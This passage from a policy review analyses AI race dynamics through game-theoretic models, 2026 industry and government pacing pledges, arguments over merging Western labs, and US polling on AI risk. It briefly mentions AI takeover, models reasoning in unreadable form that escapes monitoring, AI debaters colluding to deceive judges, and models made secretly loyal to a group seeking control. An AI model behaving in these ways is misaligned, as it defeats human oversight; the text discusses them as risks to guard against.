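Gan also varies how long takeoff would last if developers put half their computing power into research, while holding the contest sensitivity at 0.075. He resets the full-speed risk to 75% for each length, so the table shows only how the length of takeoff changes the race and leaves out any danger that comes directly from a faster takeoff.

| Takeoff at full speed | Research share three rivals choose | Takeoff that results | Risk |
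|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9 months | 79% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26 months | 70% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39 months | 66% |

Developers race harder when takeoff is short because they have less to gain from delay. An extra month of exposure adds 6.4% to the hazard in a nine-month takeoff, compared with 2.6% in an 18-month one, because the same total danger is spread over fewer months. The benefit of extra safety knowledge barely changes. The risk is slightly lower at nine months than at twelve because going from full speed to the limit saves less time.

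Lengthening the takeoff from 18 to 36 months lowers the risk by nine percentage points, while going from three developers to two lowers it by 22. The comparison probably understates how much a slower takeoff lowers the risk, since a full-speed takeoff of 36 months would very likely be less dangerous than one of nine months. The shorter takeoffs may be more relevant, because the median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model range from 9 to 18 months.

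### A lower starting risk, or safety research that does not work

Many people would consider a 75% starting risk far too high, so Gan repeats the exercise with 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the risk of an AI takeover by 2100. He again adjusts κ so that three developers put half their computing power into research.

| | Starting risk of 75% | Starting risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
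| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Value of a month when racing | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing it second | 39% | 20% |

A common rule still helps, but it now removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. A smaller advantage from a head start is also enough to explain the race, because developers give up less safety by hurrying. By Gan's formula, κ falls to about 0.01, so a year's head start improves a developer's odds by only about an eighth. If the starting risk is below about 12%, three developers would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize for being first. They would want their profits sooner, and each would ignore two-thirds of the hazard. In that case, making first place less valuable would not be enough to slow them to the original pace.

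The conclusion reverses if safety research achieves nothing, because slowing down then only adds state hazard. Suppose the risk at full speed is 75%, with state and step hazards each contributing half of *H*. If developers spend twice as long at every level, the state contribution doubles from 0.69 to 1.39, the step contribution stays at 0.69, and the total probability rises to 87.5%. The value of a month is negative, so even developers who shared a common rule and cared only about avoiding catastrophe would go as fast as possible.

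Smaller changes in the productivity of research also affect the risk. If each month of safety research produced a quarter less knowledge than Gan assumes, racing developers would go to the 95% limit and run an 89% risk. If each month produced a quarter more, the risk at the old pace would fall from 75% to 63%, but developers would speed up, which would cancel part of the reduction and leave the risk at 66%.

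### One developer slows down alone

A company worried about the race can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November. If one of three developers in the model goes much further and permanently adopts the common rule's 0.06% research share, the other two respond by cutting theirs from 50% to 35%, and the total risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three.

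Most of this gain comes from removing the careful developer's own third of the hazard, which would lower the risk to about 61% even if the rivals did not respond. Their response accounts for only about four of the 18 percentage points. Withdrawal would reduce the risk by less if the careful developer was already safer than its rivals.

The rivals slow down a little because they now have more to lose. With one competitor effectively gone, each of the remaining two has an even chance of winning the prize instead of one in three, and a catastrophe would destroy that larger expected gain. But another month of speed also raises their odds of winning by slightly more than before, which gives them a reason to speed up. In Gan's main case, these two effects cancel exactly when a developer slows down only slightly, so its rivals do not respond. With a smaller prize, they would speed up. A developer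 that voluntarily slows down by a modest amount therefore cannot count on others to follow, at least if they care only about profit and survival.

### If everyone published everything

If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the common rule's pace without any direct limit on their speed. They would share a single frontier, so nobody could improve their chance of winning the prize by hurrying. Each developer's research would also bring the danger closer for all of them, so no developer could still ignore the hazard on its rivals' frontiers. With three developers, one that did a little more research would move the shared frontier a third as far as if all three had done so. It would therefore add a third as much hazard and save a third as much time. These factors of a third cancel, so the condition is *V* = *r*, as it is under the common rule.

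This result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information can make a race more dangerous. Developers in their model learn how strong their rivals are, while developers in this one receive the discoveries that made those rivals strong.

Real open releases fall well short of the ideal. The developer of an open-weight model may keep many of the methods and much of the data private, and it releases the model only after using it. By Gan's formula, a three-month lag would multiply the publisher's odds against each rival by about 1.25, which restores some of the incentive to race. Any research a developer keeps private has the same effect. Most of today's open-weight models also come from companies behind the frontier, so they do little to stop the leaders racing each other.

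The proposal closest to full publication is the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario for a deal between the United States and China. All frontier research would take place in special data centres that kept a log of every experiment. Anybody could ask for information from the log or buy time on the computers to run their own tests. The model weights would stay inside, partly because data could leave each centre at no more than about a megabyte a second.

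The plan gives an example of Gan's argument. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable English so that people can monitor them. But each company has a reason to explore faster methods that produce reasoning nobody can read, in case a rival does so first. If everyone could see and copy the results, such a method would make the company's models somewhat less safe without giving it a lasting advantage. Confidential government audits would weaken the incentive much less, because a company could still keep its discoveries from competitors.

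Developers would still race to some extent under this plan. The AI Futures Project guesses, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would become available to outsiders. The share isn't higher because some of that progress consists of large datasets that would stay inside the company. A company with more chips could also get more out of the same published method, whereas Gan's model assumes that all developers arrive at the same time.

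Foreign and secret projects would also benefit. According to the plan, covert projects are the main drawback, but bad regulation is a greater danger. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a researcher at METR supports the idea but calls it "a very tall order", because companies would have to give up extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project itself thinks full publication makes more sense within an international deal than it would for the United States acting alone.

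## Whether rivals can keep a common pace or should merge

In Gan's model, a common rule on speed greatly lowers the risk, but somebody has to impose it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines whether two companies that care only about profit would slow down together without a government forcing them. If they would not, governments could instead merge the rivals into one project, which would end the race between them but also their checks on each other.

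### When profit alone makes two firms slow down

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the fastest possible) and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm's capability does not exceed safety knowledge. Once it does, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at a rate of λ a year. A firm advancing at full speed raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at the smaller rate β.

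In the simplest version, λ is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety. Suppose both start level with safety. If they race instead of keeping pace with it, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) a year, but they face the hazard. Both therefore earn more by racing if

λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Now suppose one firm is ahead of a rival that will never slow down. The leader can hold back to the speed of safety research until the rival catches up. This avoids the hazard for a while but costs the leader (1 − *g*)α a year in profit growth, so it pays if

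λ > (1 − *g*)α.

In an invented example, safety advances at half the maximum speed, α is 20% a year, β is 15% and the discount rate is 10%. The two cutoffs are then 2.5% and 10% a year. The last two columns of the table give the present value of each firm's profits, in years of current profit.

| Yearly hazard once capability outruns safety | Stable strategies | Value if both race | Value if both keep pace with safety |
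|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Racing only | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| 5% | Racing or keeping pace | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| 12% | Keeping pace only | 5.9 | 13.3 |

Both firms race even when the risk of disaster is 1% a year, which adds up to a 39% chance over 50 years. They count only their own lost profits, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

At 5%, each firm would prefer that both keep pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival races ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The firms can sustain the slower pace if each threatens to race for ever once the other speeds up. At 12%, a leader would hold back even against a rival that never does, so always racing is no longer a sensible strategy.

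Danger therefore deters these firms, unlike the developers in Tan's model, who assume that a rival will go ahead. The developers in Gan's model hardly respond when a rival slows down a little, but they choose one research share at the start and keep it, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and adjust.

Faster safety research also helps, because developers then give up less growth by holding back. If safety advanced at 90% of the maximum speed, keeping pace would be the only stable strategy in the example at any hazard above 2% a year.

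In this model, both firms hold back only if they are level and safety is not too far behind. A leader therefore has to let its rival catch up, because the follower keeps racing until it does. At the 5% hazard, two level firms would pause for up to about 4.6 years while safety caught up. If safety needed longer, they would earn more by racing, because waiting would mean losing too much growth while still being exposed to the hazard.

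### Why hidden models weaken restraint

Companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes visible to its rival and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival notices. The rival may then race in response, but the first firm keeps its head start and earns extra profits from it until a disaster occurs.

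Restraint can survive a longer lag when the danger is greater. By the paper's formula, the firms in the example would keep pace with a lag of up to 4.7 years at a 5% hazard, about eleven months at 3%, and two months at 2.6%, just above the lower cutoff. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely enough to make restraint worthwhile. With any lag, two firms that each expect the other to race will both race, whatever the hazard.

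The formula probably understates the problem, because in this version a hidden model is harmless until release. Real internal models can misbehave before then and help build their successors.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside each company. A firm that broke an agreed pace would then gain little, because its rival could respond at once.

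The paper covers only two firms, so the effects of a third have to be inferred. The hazard depends on the most capable system, so one firm that keeps racing undoes the benefit of a pause by the others, and each extra firm is another that might keep racing. A leader that held back would also get a shorter safe period, because the nearest of several rivals would usually be closer behind. But a third competitor could make racing less profitable, since each firm would lose customers to two advancing rivals instead of one. That would make the firms more willing to slow down if they could trust each other.

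### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Many people defend rapid development by arguing that if their company or country stops, a worse one will build superintelligence anyway. This treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building it no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Critics reply that if the risk is high enough, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too.

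Suppose winning is worth *W*, a catastrophe costs both sides *C*, and the winner's system causes one with probability *p*. If nobody builds, both get 0. Building alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pC*, which is negative when

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *C*).

Above that threshold, neither side wants to build if the other holds back. The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from coming second does not affect the threshold, because a side can come second only if the other builds.

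That harm does affect how much the sides have to trust each other. Let *W* be 1, *C* be 20 and *p* be 10%, and give each side an even chance of winning if both build. If the harm from coming second is 1, a side will build when it thinks the other is more than 55% likely to build. If the harm is 5, that threshold falls to 29%. An agreement can therefore fail between two governments that would both rather stop, because each fears losing.

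The critics' argument against the prisoner's dilemma view also depends on both sides taking the danger seriously. If the threshold is 10%, a government that put the risk at 5% would build even if it were certain its rival had stopped.

These calculations assume, as Armstrong and colleagues do, that only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe. If either system could cause it on its own, joining the race would add to the danger. With the same numbers and a loss of 1 for coming second, a side facing a rival that builds would expect to lose 2.9 by holding back and 3.8 by building too, so it would hold back whatever the rival did. Fear of a rival is therefore a better argument for racing if takeoff is fast enough for one system to determine the outcome by itself.

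In the low-hazard part of Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn more by racing together than by slowing down together, so they don't face a prisoner's dilemma. Only the public would gain from a slower pace. A law could therefore slow the race, but better communication between the firms would not.

### What companies and governments promised in 2026

The 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development deliberately, but the statement did not commit anyone to slow down.

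Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more detailed proposal in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He suggested that outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

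Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow the race. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that race. A leader has an interest in a pace that preserves its lead, whereas the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model has to give up its lead.

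Two collective agreements followed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the one at the White House, and *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) gives the full text of the other, which the press called the Paris Call.

| Agreement | Who signed | What they undertook | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, 29 September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA | Controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, a board committee to oversee them all, and regular meetings on standards | None |
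| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Developers will disclose capabilities and known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and be able to shut models down, even during training. All signers will work on common tests and on sharing information about serious incidents | None |

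The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) said it made self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of safety failures and referred only vaguely to later laws. The Paris Call contains no penalties or deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, thought it lacked means of enforcement. Google and the American and Chinese governments did not sign it.

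Neither agreement gives rivals much of the information that would help them trust each other. Under the Accord, a company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, so competitors learn nothing about its internal models. Anthropic's embedded evaluators check its safety practices and report incidents. They would help rivals keep a common pace only if they also told other companies how capable Anthropic's unreleased models were. The Paris commitment to disclose capabilities comes closer to providing this information, but it does not specify how soon a developer must disclose them.

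### How antitrust law limits an agreement

American antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing, even informally, to restrict what they produce, but generally lets each firm decide alone how to respond to its rivals. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need no contract, because each responds to what it sees the other do. This would be easier to defend in court than an agreement on speed. But at intermediate hazards, racing and restraint are both stable, so companies stuck in a race would probably have to communicate to get out of it, and doing so could get them into legal trouble. A law that set the pace would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than a deal with each other.

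### How little a company's own delay achieves

Amodei (2026) outlined such a law on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Besides requiring risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, the law would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. Regulators could also block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks.

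The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of each of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues during the postponement, so it can start the later training run with better methods.

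Waiting periods slow progress more, because developers can't use their newest model for research during the wait. In Lifland's model, if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout takeoff, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every small improvement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. To keep a common pace, rivals would therefore have to restrict research as well as large training runs, and research is harder for outsiders to observe.

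*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) noted that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt the company much, but their reaction to such a short delay is weak evidence of whether they would tolerate a long one.

### Whether a slowdown can work without China

Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He supports continued limits on chip exports to China alongside talks on safety. He also welcomed a new hotline on which the two governments can report incidents, though the hotline does not limit what either may build.

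Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown cannot make the risk very small. His group thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, far longer than America's lead. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

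In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Lifland and Amodei differ mainly over how much time alignment needs. If one or two years are enough, better chip controls and a modest domestic slowdown might provide much of that time. If alignment takes ten years, no plausible lead would be long enough, and only an agreement could help.

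Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies. If so, the American leader would have to wait while China caught up, which Amodei wants to prevent, and the many years of delay that Lifland considers necessary could be longer than profit-seeking rivals would be willing to wait. But governments may value survival more than the firms in the model do, which would make them more patient. Supporters of an international halt accept that America would lose its lead and that inspections could expose secrets.

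### Merging the Western companies

A merger would stop American companies racing each other even if they did not trust each other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, compares having one project in the United States and its allies with having several. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also supports having fewer firms, since each then puts a smaller share of its resources into speed.

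Forethought expects a single project to reduce domestic racing, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still compete and governments could restrain separate companies through regulation. A merger would also remove pressures that make companies more careful. Amodei described one such pressure. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that a company has to keep up with the race to have this influence, which encourages others to race too.

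A merger could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling computing power might speed up American research and lengthen the lead, which the project could later use for safety work. Suppose three equal American companies are three months ahead of China, and any of them would need 18 months for takeoff. If pooling their chips made research 1.7 times as fast, in line with Gan's assumption about diminishing returns, the merged project would finish in about ten and a half months, more than ten months before China. But if China merged its own companies and sped up equally, the lead would shrink to less than two months.

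Forethought adds that bureaucracy or a lack of competing ideas could slow a single project, and that China might try to obstruct it, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

It is also unclear whether merging would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but it would be a more tempting target, and attackers might strike before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, its staff and buildings could give attackers more ways in than several smaller companies did. Governments could also strengthen security at separate companies without merging them.

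Forethought guessed that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but called this guess very uncertain. A single project would have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct, less reason to sell its best systems to others, and closer ties to the government. This might make it easier for a small group to make the models secretly loyal to it and use them to seize permanent control. That would be a catastrophe, but it would not be a misaligned outcome if the AI did what the group wanted. Forethought did not expect a merger to significantly reduce the risk of AI itself taking over.

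That judgement relied partly on the belief that governments could regulate the race between Western companies. It looks weaker after the White House Accord, in which the American government left the companies to regulate themselves. The case for merging therefore depends partly on whether Congress passes a law like the one Amodei proposes.

A Western merger would also leave at least two competitors as long as China kept developing AI. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, the risk falls most when the number of developers goes from two to one, so a merger that left two would miss the largest benefit. In Polborn's model, two can even be the worst number of developers.

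### The case for keeping several developers

Supporters of a multipolar field argue that systems are more resilient when no single part can bring down the whole. They point to seL4, a small operating-system core with mathematically proven security guarantees. It gives each component access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one gains little control over the others. Supporters want to divide control of advanced AI similarly, among many specialised systems with narrow permissions.

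This is a good argument for dividing authority, but a single developer could also choose to build its systems from isolated parts. Forethought makes a related point about the internal checks that a merged project might promise. These would be a matter of policy, and a project that had become very powerful could drop them more easily than it could remove competitors.

Having several developers could also help people judge AI advice they cannot check themselves. In one proposed method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The judge has more reason to trust the result if different companies built the systems, because the systems are then less likely to collude. The evidence that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes weakens this argument, though it does not show that they would deceive people together.

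More speculatively, AI could help rivals keep agreements. Two software agents that can read each other's code might verify in advance how the other will respond, which companies and governments cannot do. If developers could prove what their training systems were running without revealing their methods, each could confirm that the others were keeping to a common pace. They might then slow down together without merging, but the proof would have to cover secret computers as well as declared ones.

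## What surveys say about public concern

Governments may find it easier to slow AI down if voters want them to. In the United States, most people say that AI is developing too fast, and large majorities want the government to regulate it. Support for halting development depends heavily on how pollsters ask, and few voters count AI among their most important issues.

Headlines about "concern" can refer to at least four opinions: dislike of the pace of AI, fear for jobs, belief that AI could escape human control, and support for a specific rule. One person can hold several of these. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver names job losses as his main concern and then brings up the killer robots in *Terminator*. But some of these opinions are much more common than others, so a high figure for one is weak evidence that another is widespread.

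### Pace, jobs, control and rules

Poll results are most consistent on the pace of AI development. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May.

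Even more people, 79%, expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). A much smaller share of employed people, 41%, is worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026).

Answers vary more on questions about losing control. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on a Public First poll for Politico, in which 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant, and 26% called it moderate.

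People who fear that AI threatens human survival may be worried about misuse rather than misalignment. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm by themselves, the option closer to misalignment. Questions about superintelligence are more relevant to misalignment. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a September survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette in which 61% of voters thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI.

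Moderate rules attract the most support. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all. The 86% probably includes many people who rarely think about an AI takeover, because safety standards could also appeal to people worried about fraud or privacy.

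The table gives the main results, with the questions paraphrased.

| Opinion | Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Pace | YouGov | 9–11 May | US adults | Is AI development moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 71% too fast, 27% about right, 2% too slowly |
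| Pace | AP-NORC, reported by Fortune | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Jobs | Gallup | 2026 | US adults | How will AI affect the number of US jobs over ten years? | 79% expect fewer |
| Jobs | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March | Employed people among 1,330 adult citizens | How worried are you about losing your job or hours to AI? | 41% somewhat or very worried |
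| Control | Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned, 25% less or not at all |
| Control | Public First, reported by The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 37% almost certain or significant, 26% moderate |
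| Control | Bryson Gillette, reported by Mousicos | Late September | 1,000 registered voters | How much control would humans keep over superintelligent AI? | 61% little or none |
| Rules | Bryson Gillette, reported by Mousicos | Late September | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |
| Rules | Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | US adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% in favour, 9% opposed |
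| Rules | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adult citizens | Has the government done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |

Small differences between the pace figures mean little, because some pollsters let people say they are not sure. The headline figures from Pew and AP-NORC are nearly identical, but among people who chose a pace, 75% in Pew's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's thought AI was advancing too quickly.

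YouGov (2026) found that the share of respondents who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from 71% in early May to 65% three weeks later. But the answers add up to 100% in the first poll and only 88% in the second, so the second poll probably let people say they were unsure. Among respondents who gave an opinion on the pace, the share rose slightly, from 71% to 74%.

### How the wording changes the answer

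The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it has an interest in finding support for it. The Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults conducted that autumn. Comparing these two surveys with polls from universities and news organisations shows how much people's answers depend on the options they are given.

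| Poll | What people could choose | Support for a halt | Support for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% | 47% for slowing down |
| Public First, reported by The Express Tribune | Pause because AI is already "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48% | 31% |
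| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Bryson Gillette | Support or oppose an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe | Just under two-thirds | Not comparable |
| AI Policy Institute | Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it | 82% | 8% |

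These proposals differ, and the pollsters sampled different groups. But the AI Policy Institute asked two questions about a ban in the same survey, and support was 42 points lower when the alternative was mandatory standards than when it was no regulation. The institute concluded that voters were rejecting the unregulated option more than they were calling for a ban. Similarly, it found 57% support for banning local data centres when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

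The Quinnipiac poll probably better shows how many Americans want a halt, because respondents could choose a slowdown instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

The 82% figure needs more caution, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, and this one mentioned no drawbacks. The same applies to the institute's most quoted result, that 86% want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. The question did not specify how the switch would work, and researchers have not found a reliable way to shut such systems down. People who want an off switch may still not support a particular law requiring one.

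The institute's results on regulation are more reliable. It asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Quinnipiac, which is not an advocacy group, found even higher support for safety standards. Advocacy groups' questions therefore do not seem to explain the majority support for regulation, though they can make support for a halt look much stronger than it is.

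In the Future of Life Institute's survey, respondents read long descriptions of advanced AI before answering. The description of "superhuman AI" mentioned enormous possible benefits and extreme risks. It also stated that such systems could outmanoeuvre human organisations, and that many researchers thought AI could go from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks. Afterwards, 64% thought developers should never build superhuman AI or should build it only after confirming that they could control it, including 30% who thought nobody should ever build it.

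That survey also asked whether various risks were good or bad reasons *not* to develop superhuman AI, and 23% of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason. Some of them may have thought extinction too unlikely to count, but the question was complicated and others probably misread it. People who knew more about what AI can already do were more likely to call extinction a good reason, at 79% compared with 48% of those who knew least.

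Asking about "concern" also produces higher numbers than asking what people expect. YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Someone might be very concerned about that possibility even if they consider it remote. When the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, about 25% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, whereas 73% of respondents told Quinnipiac in September that they were concerned about human survival.

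Naming AI in the question may affect people's answers less than expected. In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race without naming one, and 41% were concerned.

### What people would give up

When Quinnipiac asked about safety standards, it told people that the standards might slow AI development. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so many of them would see this as an advantage rather than a drawback. A harder test would be to ask whether they would still support the standards if AI services became more expensive or less useful.

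Having to pay a cost themselves can greatly reduce people's support for a proposal. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll in which only 12% supported a new data centre if it would raise monthly energy prices by $50. This shows that costs reduce support for building AI, but not whether they would also reduce support for regulating it.

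Competition with China is the most common argument against slowing down. For *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI. 43% said it was extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. Fortune reported that slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll considered competing with China a highly important goal for government AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

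More people support competition when a survey presents it as a reason to develop AI than when it lists competition among several priorities. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, although most of the same respondents wanted a pause until developers proved AI safe.

Many Americans evidently want both slower AI progress and an American lead. In Pew's two polls, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 77% said that leading was at least somewhat important. Even with the smallest possible overlap, 40% of adults would hold both views. They would presumably prefer a slowdown that included China, but the polls don't show what they would want if China refused.

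Their answer might depend on who they think is ahead. When Pew asked Americans which country was more advanced in AI, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, and a third were not sure. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about three months on common tests, so some people may oppose a slowdown because they mistakenly think their country is already behind.

International coordination is less popular than domestic rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on safety standards and 26% opposed it, while 71% supported mandatory testing before release and 13% opposed it.

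### How much weight voters give to AI

Salience is the weight people give an issue when they vote or act, and it can be low even when most people hold an opinion. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 58% of respondents opposed building superintelligent AI. Even if all of the 6% opposed it, they would equal only about a tenth of that share.

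The comparison is rough because The Argument polled voters before a series of public warnings in September, while Bryson Gillette polled at the end of that month. The issue may have become more important to voters in between. Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could influence the midterm elections in November, but asking people whether they oppose a technology doesn't show whether they would change their vote because of it.

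Voters who wanted to act on the issue had no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Thirty-one percent of adults approved of President Trump's handling of AI.

When YouGov asked what was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, more people chose nuclear weapons (70%) and world war (67%) than AI (44%). Some of AI's more ordinary effects may also get more attention than a loss of control. In the poll that RealClearPolling described, 29% of people were most concerned about higher electricity costs as AI improves, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses.

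This could change quickly. In a discussion of The Argument's results, one speaker compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that Americans opposed ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but it became clear how badly the issue would hurt Republicans only when the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. Another speaker worried that AI would become a leading issue only after a crisis. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, 74% of voters expected AI to become more important politically.

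### Change since 2023

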